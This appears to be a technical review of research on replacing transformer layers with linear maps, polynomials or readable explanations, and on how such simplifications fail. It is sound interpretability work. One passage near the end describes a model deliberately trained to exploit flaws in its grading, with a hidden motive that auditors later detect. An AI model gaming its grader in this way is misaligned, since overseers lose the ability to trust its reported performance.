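| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: 3.1% | layer 6: 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: 7.4% | layer 2: 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | layer 10: 1.9% | layer 0: 513% |

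In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one layer from 2 to 15 degrades performance by between 1.6% and 2.5%. Middle layers in Pythia-2.8B can also be replaced with little effect, with degradation below 4% for each of layers 7 to 15, but the nonlinearity in its first layer is essential.

Balogh suspects that the order of computation explains the difference between the families. In GPT-2, each feed-forward layer receives the output of the attention layer before it, whereas in Pythia the two run in parallel, which may leave the feed-forward layer with more to compute. The families also differ in their training data and in how they represent word order, so these results don't establish the cause.

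Perplexity can rise only slightly even when the loss changes a lot on particular tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raises the loss by 0.003 at the median position, but by at least 0.45 at one position in twenty, where the correct token loses over a third of its probability. Those positions alone would raise the average loss by more than 0.022, which raises perplexity by about 2%. This is roughly the total increase from replacing the layer, so the increases and decreases in loss at the other positions must nearly cancel.

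### Choosing when to use the linear map

Balogh also trained a gate to select either the linear map or the full layer at each position. The gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input. For its training data, Balogh labeled a position safe for the linear map if replacing the layer with the map increased the loss there by no more than the median amount.

In the GPT-2 models, gates sent 25% to 56% of positions through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Random selection could also keep the increase this small. At layer 8, where using the linear map at every position raises perplexity by 1.6%, using it at a random 40% should raise it by only about 0.6%. The gates do seem to beat chance, since at 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium they brought perplexity slightly below the original, by 0.10% at best. But given one position where the linear map is safe to use and one where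 it isn't, a gate ranks them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time.

A token's identity did not reliably predict whether it needed the full layer 12, although the gates had at first appeared to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that on average needed the full layer in one set of Wikipedia articles. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of these tokens appeared often enough to check. Of those 149, only 47 still needed the full layer, and 40 now did better with the linear map. In passages of fiction, 22 out of 100 still needed the full layer. The average harm from using the linear map for a token in one text had almost no correlation with the harm in another.

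Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends entirely on context. But chance may explain part of the list's failure. A token needed only ten appearances and an average penalty above 0.05 to get on the list, and a single appearance with a penalty of 0.45 adds 0.045 to an average over ten. Many tokens could have got on the list because of one unusual sentence. Either way, nobody can use such a list to decide where a linear map is safe.

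### Four linear layers and the effect of fine-tuning

Replacing layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium together raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09, or 17.9%. If replacing each layer alone raises perplexity by at most 2.5%, replacing all four should raise it by at most about 10%, so the errors evidently compound.

Balogh then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, keeping the linear maps fixed, until its perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original's. Fine-tuning the unmodified GPT-2 Medium lowered its perplexity by 14.8%, so the 10.2% reduction does not show that the linear layers helped. With longer training, the version with four linear layers reached a 13.5% reduction, still less than the unmodified model's.

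Only a two-phase version did better than ordinary fine-tuning, at 17.3%. After the first round of fine-tuning, Balogh added gates that mix each of the four original layers with its linear replacement, and trained only the gates. On average the mixture was 64% linear. Balogh takes this result to confirm that the nonlinear layers were harmful, but the two-phase model still contains them, along with the linear maps and 262,000 gate parameters. The extra parameters might explain the advantage.

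### How much of a layer's variance is linear

*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured R² directly for every feed-forward layer in three small models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function (GELU), while llama-160m has gated SwiGLU neurons.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
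| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Linearity varies across layers in nearly opposite ways in GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. Layer 1 is almost linear in GPT-2 and mostly nonlinear in Pythia, and layer 8 is the reverse. The activation function therefore doesn't determine how linear a layer is. Whipp calls linearity a learned property, although the two models also differ in how their attention and feed-forward layers are arranged, which Balogh considers important.

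Measuring R² by training a linear layer can make the original layer look much more nonlinear than it is if training stops too early. After 3,000 training steps, a linear replacement for GPT-2's layer 1 had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact formula gives 0.95. The layer's inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and gradient descent learns very slowly along the directions with little variation, so training would have needed about 50,000 steps.

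A single high-variance output can also give a whole layer a high R². Suppose one of a layer's 100 outputs has a variance of 9,900 and is exactly linear, while the other 99 each have a variance of 1 and no linear part. The layer's R² is 0.99. GPT-2's layer 2 is similar. Its R² is 0.996, but the median R² of its individual outputs is 0.16, and a rank-one linear map captures nearly all of the explained variance. Layer 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower R² of 0.92, but its individual outputs are generally much closer to linear, with a median R² of 0.89.

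Whipp next tested whether the nonlinear remainder consists of simple products of inputs. Adding 16 products of weighted sums to the linear map raised R² by less than 0.01 in the median layer and by 0.13 at most, and the more nonlinear layers did not gain more. This held even for the gated model, whose neurons compute products by design. But 16 products are few for a layer with 3,072 neurons, so the remainder could still consist of many products.

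Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles to see whether the results depend on the text. The profiles barely changed. They correlated with the Wikipedia profiles at 0.95 to 0.99, and R² changed by an average of 0.03 to 0.07. However, Whipp fitted new maps to each text, so this shows that the same layers are linear on different texts but doesn't show whether the same linear map works on all of them. Balogh's results with four linear layers suggest that it may not. Before fine-tuning, the maps fitted on Wikipedia raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia and by 36.7% on LAMBADA's passages of fiction.

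### Why a poor fit can be harmless and a good fit harmful

Balogh finds that the middle layers of GPT-2 medium and large can be replaced with almost no increase in perplexity, while Whipp finds that a linear map explains only 22% to 40% of the variance in layers 5 to 9 of GPT-2 small. The results seem to conflict partly because the models differ, but probably mainly because Whipp uses R² to measure the fit to a layer's own output, while Balogh uses perplexity to measure the effect on the whole model's output.

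A transformer adds each layer's output to a running sum, which later layers take as input. Suppose the sum has a variance of 100 when it reaches a middle layer, and the layer's output has a variance of 1. Replacing the layer with a linear map that has an R² of 0.25 gives an error with a variance of 0.75, less than 1% of the sum's variance. If the first layer instead receives a sum with a variance of 1 and adds an output with a variance of 100, a linear map with an R² of 0.96 gives an error with a variance of 4. That is four times the variance of the sum the layer received, which held all the model's information about the token at that point.

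In Whipp's own measurements, a higher R² did not always mean a smaller increase in perplexity. Replacing layer 0 of llama-160m, with an R² of 0.96, added 76 points to a perplexity of about 41, while replacing layer 0 of GPT-2, with an R² of only 0.79, added 2.6 points to about 64. Adding the 16 products to the map for llama's layer 0 raised R² by just 0.002 but reduced the increase in perplexity from 76 points to 43, so later layers can evidently depend heavily on a tiny share of a layer's variance.

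A small increase in perplexity after replacing a layer with a linear map is weak evidence that the layer is linear, because the layer may contribute little. Comparing this increase with the one from deleting the layer would help separate the two explanations.

Both papers tested Pythia-160M. Their results for layer 2 are close, since Balogh's 118% rise in perplexity is about 53 points and Whipp reports 56. For layer 0, Balogh found a rise of 17%, or about 8 points, while Whipp found 52. Balogh's fit included a small penalty on large weights and Whipp's did not, which can make a big difference when some input directions hardly vary. So even for the same layer of the same model, the rise in perplexity can depend on how one fits the map.

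Here too, fine-tuning made the effect of the replacement harder to judge. When Whipp fine-tuned the linear replacement for GPT-2's layer 1 on Wikipedia text, perplexity fell to 6.9 points below the original model's, but fine-tuning the original layer in the same way lowered it by 20.7 points.

### Larger models and many layers at once

Whipp fitted linear maps to two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a larger model with gated neurons, and found an R² of 0.04 to 0.07. For the median output, the linear map predicted new data worse than a constant would. A map with 2,048 inputs can easily overfit a small sample, so the true R² values may be somewhat higher.

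Most experiments on larger models replace whole transformer blocks, which contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) replaced the last of Mistral 7B's 32 blocks with a linear map that has 34 times fewer parameters. This raised perplexity by 1.71 from a baseline of about 11.3. Skipping only the block's feed-forward layer raised it by 3.05, so the linear map preserves some of what is lost by skipping that layer.

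Salfati also reports that R² rises steadily with depth in Mistral 7B, from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. The values in between are hard to interpret because Salfati fitted each map on 8,192 tokens and apparently computed R² on the same tokens. In a sample of that size, an unregularized linear map with 4,096 inputs can explain about half the variance of pure noise.

Replacing several blocks went much worse than replacing one. When Salfati replaced five in sequence, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement adds its own error to the running sum and changes the inputs to later blocks, so the maps for those blocks have to fit activity unlike the original model's.

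Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, compared linear maps with plain removal in two 32-block models. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, on which both original models score 70.2 and guessing would score about 34.

| Blocks replaced | Mistral-7B, removed | Mistral-7B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, removed | Llama-3.1-8B, linear |
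|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| 8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| 12 | 37.3 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 50.4 |

Replacing blocks with linear maps works better than removing them, though part of the difference may be because each method chooses its own blocks. Making a quarter of the blocks linear still lowers performance by about 11 points.

Attention layers were easier to replace than blocks. With 8 attention layers replaced by linear maps, Mistral-7B scored 70.0 and Llama-3.1-8B 69.8. In Llama-3.1-70B, Erdogan and colleagues replaced 32 of the 80 attention layers without lowering the average, and removing 32 instead lowered it by only 0.3 points. The linear maps act on each token separately, so the replaced layers no longer move information between tokens. Replacing 54 layers lowered the average from 76.0 to 65.4, while removing 54 lowered it to 48.3. The larger drop from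 replacing blocks therefore probably comes largely from their feed-forward layers, where the neurons are.

Other methods replace several consecutive blocks with one map. Shopkhoev and Ali (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, report removing up to 25% of a model this way while keeping about 90% of its performance, without retraining. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes a similar correction that takes the full running sum as its input. This correction scored higher than ReplaceMe in every comparison, and in one test on Vicuna-7B, ReplaceMe's map performed worse than removing the blocks without replacing them.

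In image models, too, which blocks are easiest to replace depends on the model. *TOAST* (2024) reports that replacing the last block of DeiT-S, a small image classifier, with a linear map lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 73.85% to 73.78%. Replacing the last two blocks lowered it to 70.01%. In DINOv2, another family of image models, the last blocks were the hardest to replace. Within each model, the same blocks were easiest and hardest to replace across datasets, much as Whipp's profiles stayed the same across texts.

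### Polynomial approximations

Unlike linear maps, polynomials can represent products of inputs. Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, convert a trained network into a polynomial by replacing each activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero and working through the network layer by layer. The degrees multiply across layers, so two hidden layers with expansions of degree 3 give a polynomial of degree 9, which has 92,378 terms if the network has ten inputs. The expansions are accurate only near zero, so large pre-activations can cause large errors.

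Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead find the polynomial with the smallest average error. Their method covers networks with one hidden layer, gated or not, and needs no sample of activity, because they assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. For the linear fit they use Stein's lemma, which implies that a neuron with activation function φ and pre-activation z satisfies

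Cov(φ(z), x_j) = E[φ′(z)]·Cov(z, x_j)

for every input x_j. The best linear fit therefore gives each neuron the average slope of its activation function. For a ReLU this is the share of inputs on which it fires, as in the earlier calculation for a single neuron. For a quadratic fit, they treat every product x_i·x_j as an additional input and solve the same kind of least-squares problem.

They tested this on a ReLU network trained to recognise MNIST digits, and modelled the images as a mixture of ten normal distributions, one per digit. The exact quadratic solution for this mixture required too much computation, so they started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by gradient descent. At the end of training, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear fit became much worse while the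 quadratic fit stayed about equally good, which suggests that the network was learning to use products of pixels.

These figures are for artificial inputs drawn from the mixture. To test whether the fits also capture what the network does on other inputs, Belrose and Rigg used the linear fit to attack the original network. The linear fit responds to only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images, and they erased some or all of these from every test image. Erasing four brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Erasing all ten reduced it to roughly chance, though a person could still read the digits.

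The attack is good evidence that the linear fit finds directions the network relies on, but weaker evidence that the fit could replace the network. By Stein's lemma, the fit's coefficients equal the network's average sensitivity to each pixel, and these averages can reveal important directions even in a network that is far from linear.

The success of quadratics on MNIST is also compatible with Whipp's finding that products help little in language models. Belrose and Rigg allowed every product of two pixels, 307,720 in all, whereas Whipp allowed only 16 products of weighted sums. Recognising digits is also much easier than predicting text. A full quadratic would hardly simplify a large language model, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs would need about 34 billion coefficients, more than four times the number of parameters in all of Mistral 7B.

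## Replacing neurons with functions people can read

A linear map can replace a layer well without making clear what the layer does. For one layer of the smallest GPT-2, such a map has about 590,000 weights. A stricter test is to describe in words what a neuron responds to, predict its activity from that description alone, and run the network with the predictions in place of the real activity. If the output hardly changes, the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that affects the output.

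### Predicting activity from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, the procedure is to

1. run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and collect those that activate the neuron most;
2. show these to GPT-4, a much larger model, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to;
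3. give GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activity on each token;
4. compare the predictions with the real activity.

The simplest comparison is the correlation between predicted and real activity. The ablation score goes further and puts the predicted activity into the network:

score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean).

D(predicted) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, between the model's original output and its output when the predicted activity replaces the neuron's real activity. D(mean) is the same quantity when the neuron's mean activity is used instead. A score of 1 means the output stays the same, and 0 means the explanation works no better than the mean.

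Ablation scores take a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over half a percent scored 0.8 or more.

Even these explanations were often wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them on new sentences. The neurons fired on only 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and only half of the words they fired on fitted the explanations. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

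The high scores were possible because each was computed from only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it and so reveals the mistake is about 0.5%. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many other common scores also stay the same after massive changes to which inputs count as examples of a concept.

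Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their explanations suggest. Suppose a neuron is said to represent years, and the model has to complete "The year after 2023 is". If the explanation is right, giving the neuron the activity it has on a sentence about another year should change the answer to the year after that one. They found no evidence that the neurons have this kind of effect. A neuron that represents the year could still fail this test, because changing it may not change the answer if other neurons also represent the year.

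### What the strongest activations leave out

Another weakness of explanations based on the strongest activations is that they leave out a neuron's effect on the output when its activity is moderate. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of the effect is left out. They treated each feature map in ResNet-50, an image classifier, as a neuron, set each neuron to zero in turn, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

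| Photographs with the strongest activity | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

A photograph in the top 100 matters almost eight times as much as an average one, but the top 100 are so few that together they account for only 1.5% of the effect. Some popular methods for describing neurons use only the top 15 or the top 100.

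These figures probably exaggerate how much a description has to cover, because Oikarinen and Weng compared each neuron's activity with zero, which can make even a nearly constant neuron look important. Comparing the activity with its mean would give more weight to photographs that produce unusual activity.

Lower activations can also have a different meaning. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower levels it responds to dogs and similar animals. To capture both, Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The explanation of this neuron begins

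2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + ...

and each concept stands for the probability that it appears in the photograph, as estimated by a separate model trained on images and captions. They choose the concepts and weights by regression on the neuron's activity across the whole dataset.

For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the predictions from these explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activity, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. But when Oikarinen and Weng put the predictions into the network, the average ablation score was only 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier method. Their version of the score uses the change in the classifier's loss.

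The ablation score is much lower than the correlation because predictions with a correlation of 0.38 are only slightly more accurate than the mean. If predictions have the right scale and a correlation of r with the real activity, their typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always predicting the mean. At r = 0.38 this factor is 0.925, so the error is only 7.5% smaller. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 0.07, which matches the measured score.

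| Correlation with real activity | Expected ablation score |
|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 0.995 | 0.9 |

By this estimate, even the explanations that counted as good in GPT-2 XL would preserve less than half of what a neuron adds beyond its mean. Each score is for a single neuron, with every other neuron still working normally.

### Rewriting a whole layer

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace all the neurons in the feed-forward part of Pythia-160M's sixth layer at once. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe, so Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original. It has 32,768 units, but only the 32 most active ones contribute on any token, which encourages each unit to specialise. The transcoder also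 includes a linear map from the layer's input to its output.

The transcoder alone made the model considerably worse, even without written explanations. It raised the model's loss to about that of a Pythia-160M checkpoint trained on only a quarter of the data.

A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit. For every unit and every token tested, Llama 3 8B read the explanation and the preceding text and estimated the unit's activity on a scale from 0 to 10. Its estimates were much too high overall, so Paulo and Belrose adjusted them to match the distribution of each unit's real activity and again kept only the 32 highest. Testing 10,000 tokens took 327 million predictions.

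With all the units simulated, the loss matched that of a Pythia model trained on only 10% to 15% of the data. Replacing the layer's output with zero had a similar effect. The best constant would be at least as hard to beat, since zero is itself a constant.

Paulo and Belrose also replaced the activity of some units with predictions based on their explanations and kept the real activity of the others. When they replaced the units with the best explanations, the loss was slightly lower than when they set those units to zero. When they picked the units at random, the loss was higher than when they set them to zero.

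Part of the problem was that the adjustment relied on a fairly small sample of predictions. With a more accurate adjustment, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. Paulo and Belrose expect that ten times as many predictions would be enough to achieve this in practice, but making them would have cost too much.

### How precise an explanation has to be

A larger problem is that the explanations rarely specify when a unit should be inactive. On any token, 32 units are active and 32,736 are not. Suppose the simulator correctly activates all 32 but also activates 1% of the inactive units. That adds 327 false activations, about ten times the number of units that should be active. To make only about three such mistakes, the simulator would have to leave about 99.99% of the inactive units inactive.

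The actual figure was about 80%, which means more than 6,500 mistakes per token. Adjusting the predictions removed most of these mistakes, but it also silenced many units that should have been active.

An explanation such as "years" may be true but useless as a replacement if the unit responds only to years in the titles of court cases, because it doesn't exclude all the other years. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar units, so that it has to describe how they differ. Explanations also have to be more precise as the number of units grows. Splitting a layer into more specialised units makes each one easier to describe, but it leaves more units for the simulator to get wrong.

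These explanations are simple to read, but using them requires a simulator with 50 times as many parameters as the whole of Pythia-160M. The simulator also supplies a great deal of knowledge that the explanations leave out. Even if a rewritten layer did work, some of what a reader needs to understand it would still be hidden inside the simulator.

A short computer program avoids this problem because its text specifies exactly what it does. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies this idea to attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. The paper reports that readable programs could replace 30% to 40% of a model's heads without reducing its ability to answer questions.

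This is a much better result than anyone has reported for feed-forward neurons, but removing attention also does less damage, as Erdogan and colleagues found when they removed whole attention layers. Some of the programs may succeed because the heads they replace did little. However, replacing a head raised perplexity less when the program matched the head's attention pattern more closely, which is some evidence that the programs capture what heads do.

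### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

Paulo and Belrose replaced the original neurons with specialised units because they expected the originals to be too hard to interpret. Many researchers do the same with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. The researchers then look for a circuit, a small group of units that is enough to produce some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits of ordinary neurons can be just as small.

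The main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and lower after "The parent". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

Arora and colleagues estimate each neuron's contribution to m from its change in activity between the singular and plural sentences, multiplied by the slope of m with respect to that activity. When computing the slopes, they treat the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers. They keep the neurons with the largest contributions and set all the others to their means. The faithfulness of the circuit is

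(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its mean. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also do the reverse, setting the circuit to its means and leaving the other neurons alone. The same fraction should then be close to 0, which shows that the other neurons can't do the job without the circuit.

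About 200 neurons were enough to bring both numbers close to their ideal values, averaged over four types of sentence. That is less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Sparse autoencoders needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of a feed-forward layer instead of its hidden neurons, which is partly why they favoured autoencoders. Circuits made of those outputs were about 100 times larger.

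The other 99.95% of neurons are not necessarily redundant. All the test sentences are alike, so a neuron that helps the model recognise English, or expect a verb, has nearly the same activity on each of them. Its mean activity is therefore a good replacement for it, but only on these sentences. The faithfulness measure also covers only the choice between two verb forms, so the model could become much worse at predicting all other words without any loss of faithfulness.

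Other tasks need other neurons, so we can learn almost nothing from a small circuit for one task about how many neurons are unused across all tasks. If each of 10,000 tasks needed its own random set of 200 neurons, only about 1% of the model's neurons would be unused. Real tasks probably share many neurons, so the unused fraction could be larger.

Even 200 neurons are hard to understand if they interact in complicated ways. Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness.

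In another experiment, they looked at how a chat-trained version of the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Adjusting the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not change the answer.

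Changing the activity of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on more than half of 50 similar questions.

This is better evidence for the descriptions than correlations are, because it tests how the neurons affect the output. But Arora and colleagues scaled the neurons' real activity up or down rather than replacing it with predictions from the descriptions. They also selected the 23 neurons by hand, and the simple explanation about Texas leaves out the other 234 neurons.

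### What a matching output proves

Suppose someone did find readable replacements that kept the output almost unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much that would prove, since two mechanisms can compute the same function. One network might multiply a and b directly, while another computes

((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4,

which always equals ab. No comparison of outputs can tell them apart. An experimenter who can reach inside the networks can, because only the second has a part that computes (a − b)², and disabling that part changes its answer to (a + b)²/4.

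*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises this objection to a recent method from Anthropic. The method, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one language model to describe another model's internal activity on a token, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance. Each token gets a new description, so the method doesn't provide a fixed replacement for any neuron, but it relies on the same kind of evidence. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activity, not that it explains the activity.

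The experiments partly support them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make many false claims about the text the model is reading, and that further training doesn't reduce the rate. Removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training kept improving the reconstruction but made the descriptions less useful for some purposes, such as working out when a book was written.

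Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse and changed the model's activity to match. The edit redirected the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but point out that they don't establish what the activity represents. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description changed the model's choices, but the activity could encode either a belief about rewards or just an instruction.

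A small rise in loss can also be misleading, especially in a strong model. Suppose that halving a model's loss takes 100 times as much computing power in training. If a replacement raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, the model is as good as one trained with 36% of the original computing power. If it raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.5, the model is only as good as one trained with 7%. The same increase of 0.5 may therefore mean that the stronger model has lost much more structure.

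Scores that compare the replacement with a ruined model can hide this. If the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.8 with the replacement and 10 for a ruined model, the replacement preserves 90% of the difference between the original and ruined models. Under the same assumption, though, the model with the replacement is only as good as one trained with 11% of the computing power. Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by comparing their rewritten model with earlier stages of its own training. Such comparisons still measure only performance, so they don't show how many of the model's mechanisms have survived.

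Despite these objections, a simple replacement can be useful even if it works differently from the original. Someone who wants to know what a network will output needs a replacement that gives the same output, whether it multiplies a and b directly or subtracts two squares. The mechanism matters if they want to edit the network or predict its behaviour on inputs unlike those in the test.

Imperfect descriptions can be useful too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in how it was graded. Using the descriptions, some investigators discovered this motive without seeing any of the training data. But Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods of reading a model's internal activity, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would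 change the model's behaviour.

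## Whether simplifications hold on other inputs

Removing the same neurons can do little harm at some tokens and a great deal at others. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, found an example while testing Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that reads text and images, on locating liver lesions in CT scans. Lee set the feed-forward outputs of three layers at a time to zero and measured the average loss on 80 correct answers.

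| Outputs set to zero | Loss | Answers with a higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | |
| Layers 19–21, image tokens | 0.697 | 49 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21, text tokens | 1.331 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 4–6, image tokens | 1.274 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 28–30, image tokens | 0.608 | 23 of 80 |

Removing layers 19 to 21 raised the loss by 0.044 at image tokens and by 0.678 at text tokens, so a test on image tokens alone could make these layers seem almost redundant. The difference may be partly because the model predicts its answer at text tokens, and a change at an image token can affect the answer only through attention. But the result for layers 4 to 6 shows that such changes can matter a lot. Lee warns that the test covers one task and doesn't show that any of these layers are unused in general. The test also removed whole layers, so it doesn't show which neurons mattered.

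A replacement that fits well on one kind of input can be badly wrong on another. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the earlier calculation gave the line 0.977z + 0.054, with a mean squared error of 0.005. Suppose z has this distribution on ordinary prose, but on computer code its mean is −2, with the same variance. On code, the neuron then almost always outputs 0, while the line usually outputs large negative numbers. The line's mean squared error there is about 4.6, almost 900 times its error on prose.

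### Simplified attention on unfamiliar brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of small transformers on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer models on strings of brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

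Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer rather than the neurons. Attention compares a list of numbers for the current token (its query) with a list for each token it can draw on (its key), and draws most on the tokens that match best. The researchers ran each model on 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most.

With four directions left, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings with more than ten levels of nesting, the original was correct about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight directions failed on some strings with 11 and 12 levels that the original handled correctly.

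The directions with the most variance seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That may be enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones require finer distinctions that account for little of the variance.

A simplification can also be more accurate than the original. In another version, the layer used only the best-matching token. This rule needs no sample of data, and it matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who used it to predict the original's behavior would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

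Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time. Among characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models matched it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. When they simplified one head that helps copy words from earlier in the code, the match was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. But more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so changing the input doesn't always expose an error.

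### What compressed image classifiers lose

Even on familiar inputs, a simplified network can get worse at a few kinds of them while keeping its average accuracy. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared groups of 30 ImageNet classifiers. One group kept all its weights, while in the others training gradually set the smallest weights to zero.

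| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a changed label, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. An image has a changed label if the label predicted most often by the 30 compressed networks differs from the one predicted most often by the 30 originals.

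Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, so by chance about 50 of the 1,000 classes should seem affected even if none are. The 68 classes at 30% are barely more than that, but the 372 at 70% are far more. Some images also change labels very easily. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy practically the same but changed the label of 2,019 images.

The images whose predicted labels changed were already hard for the original networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. People who reviewed a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the changes may therefore not have made the predictions worse.

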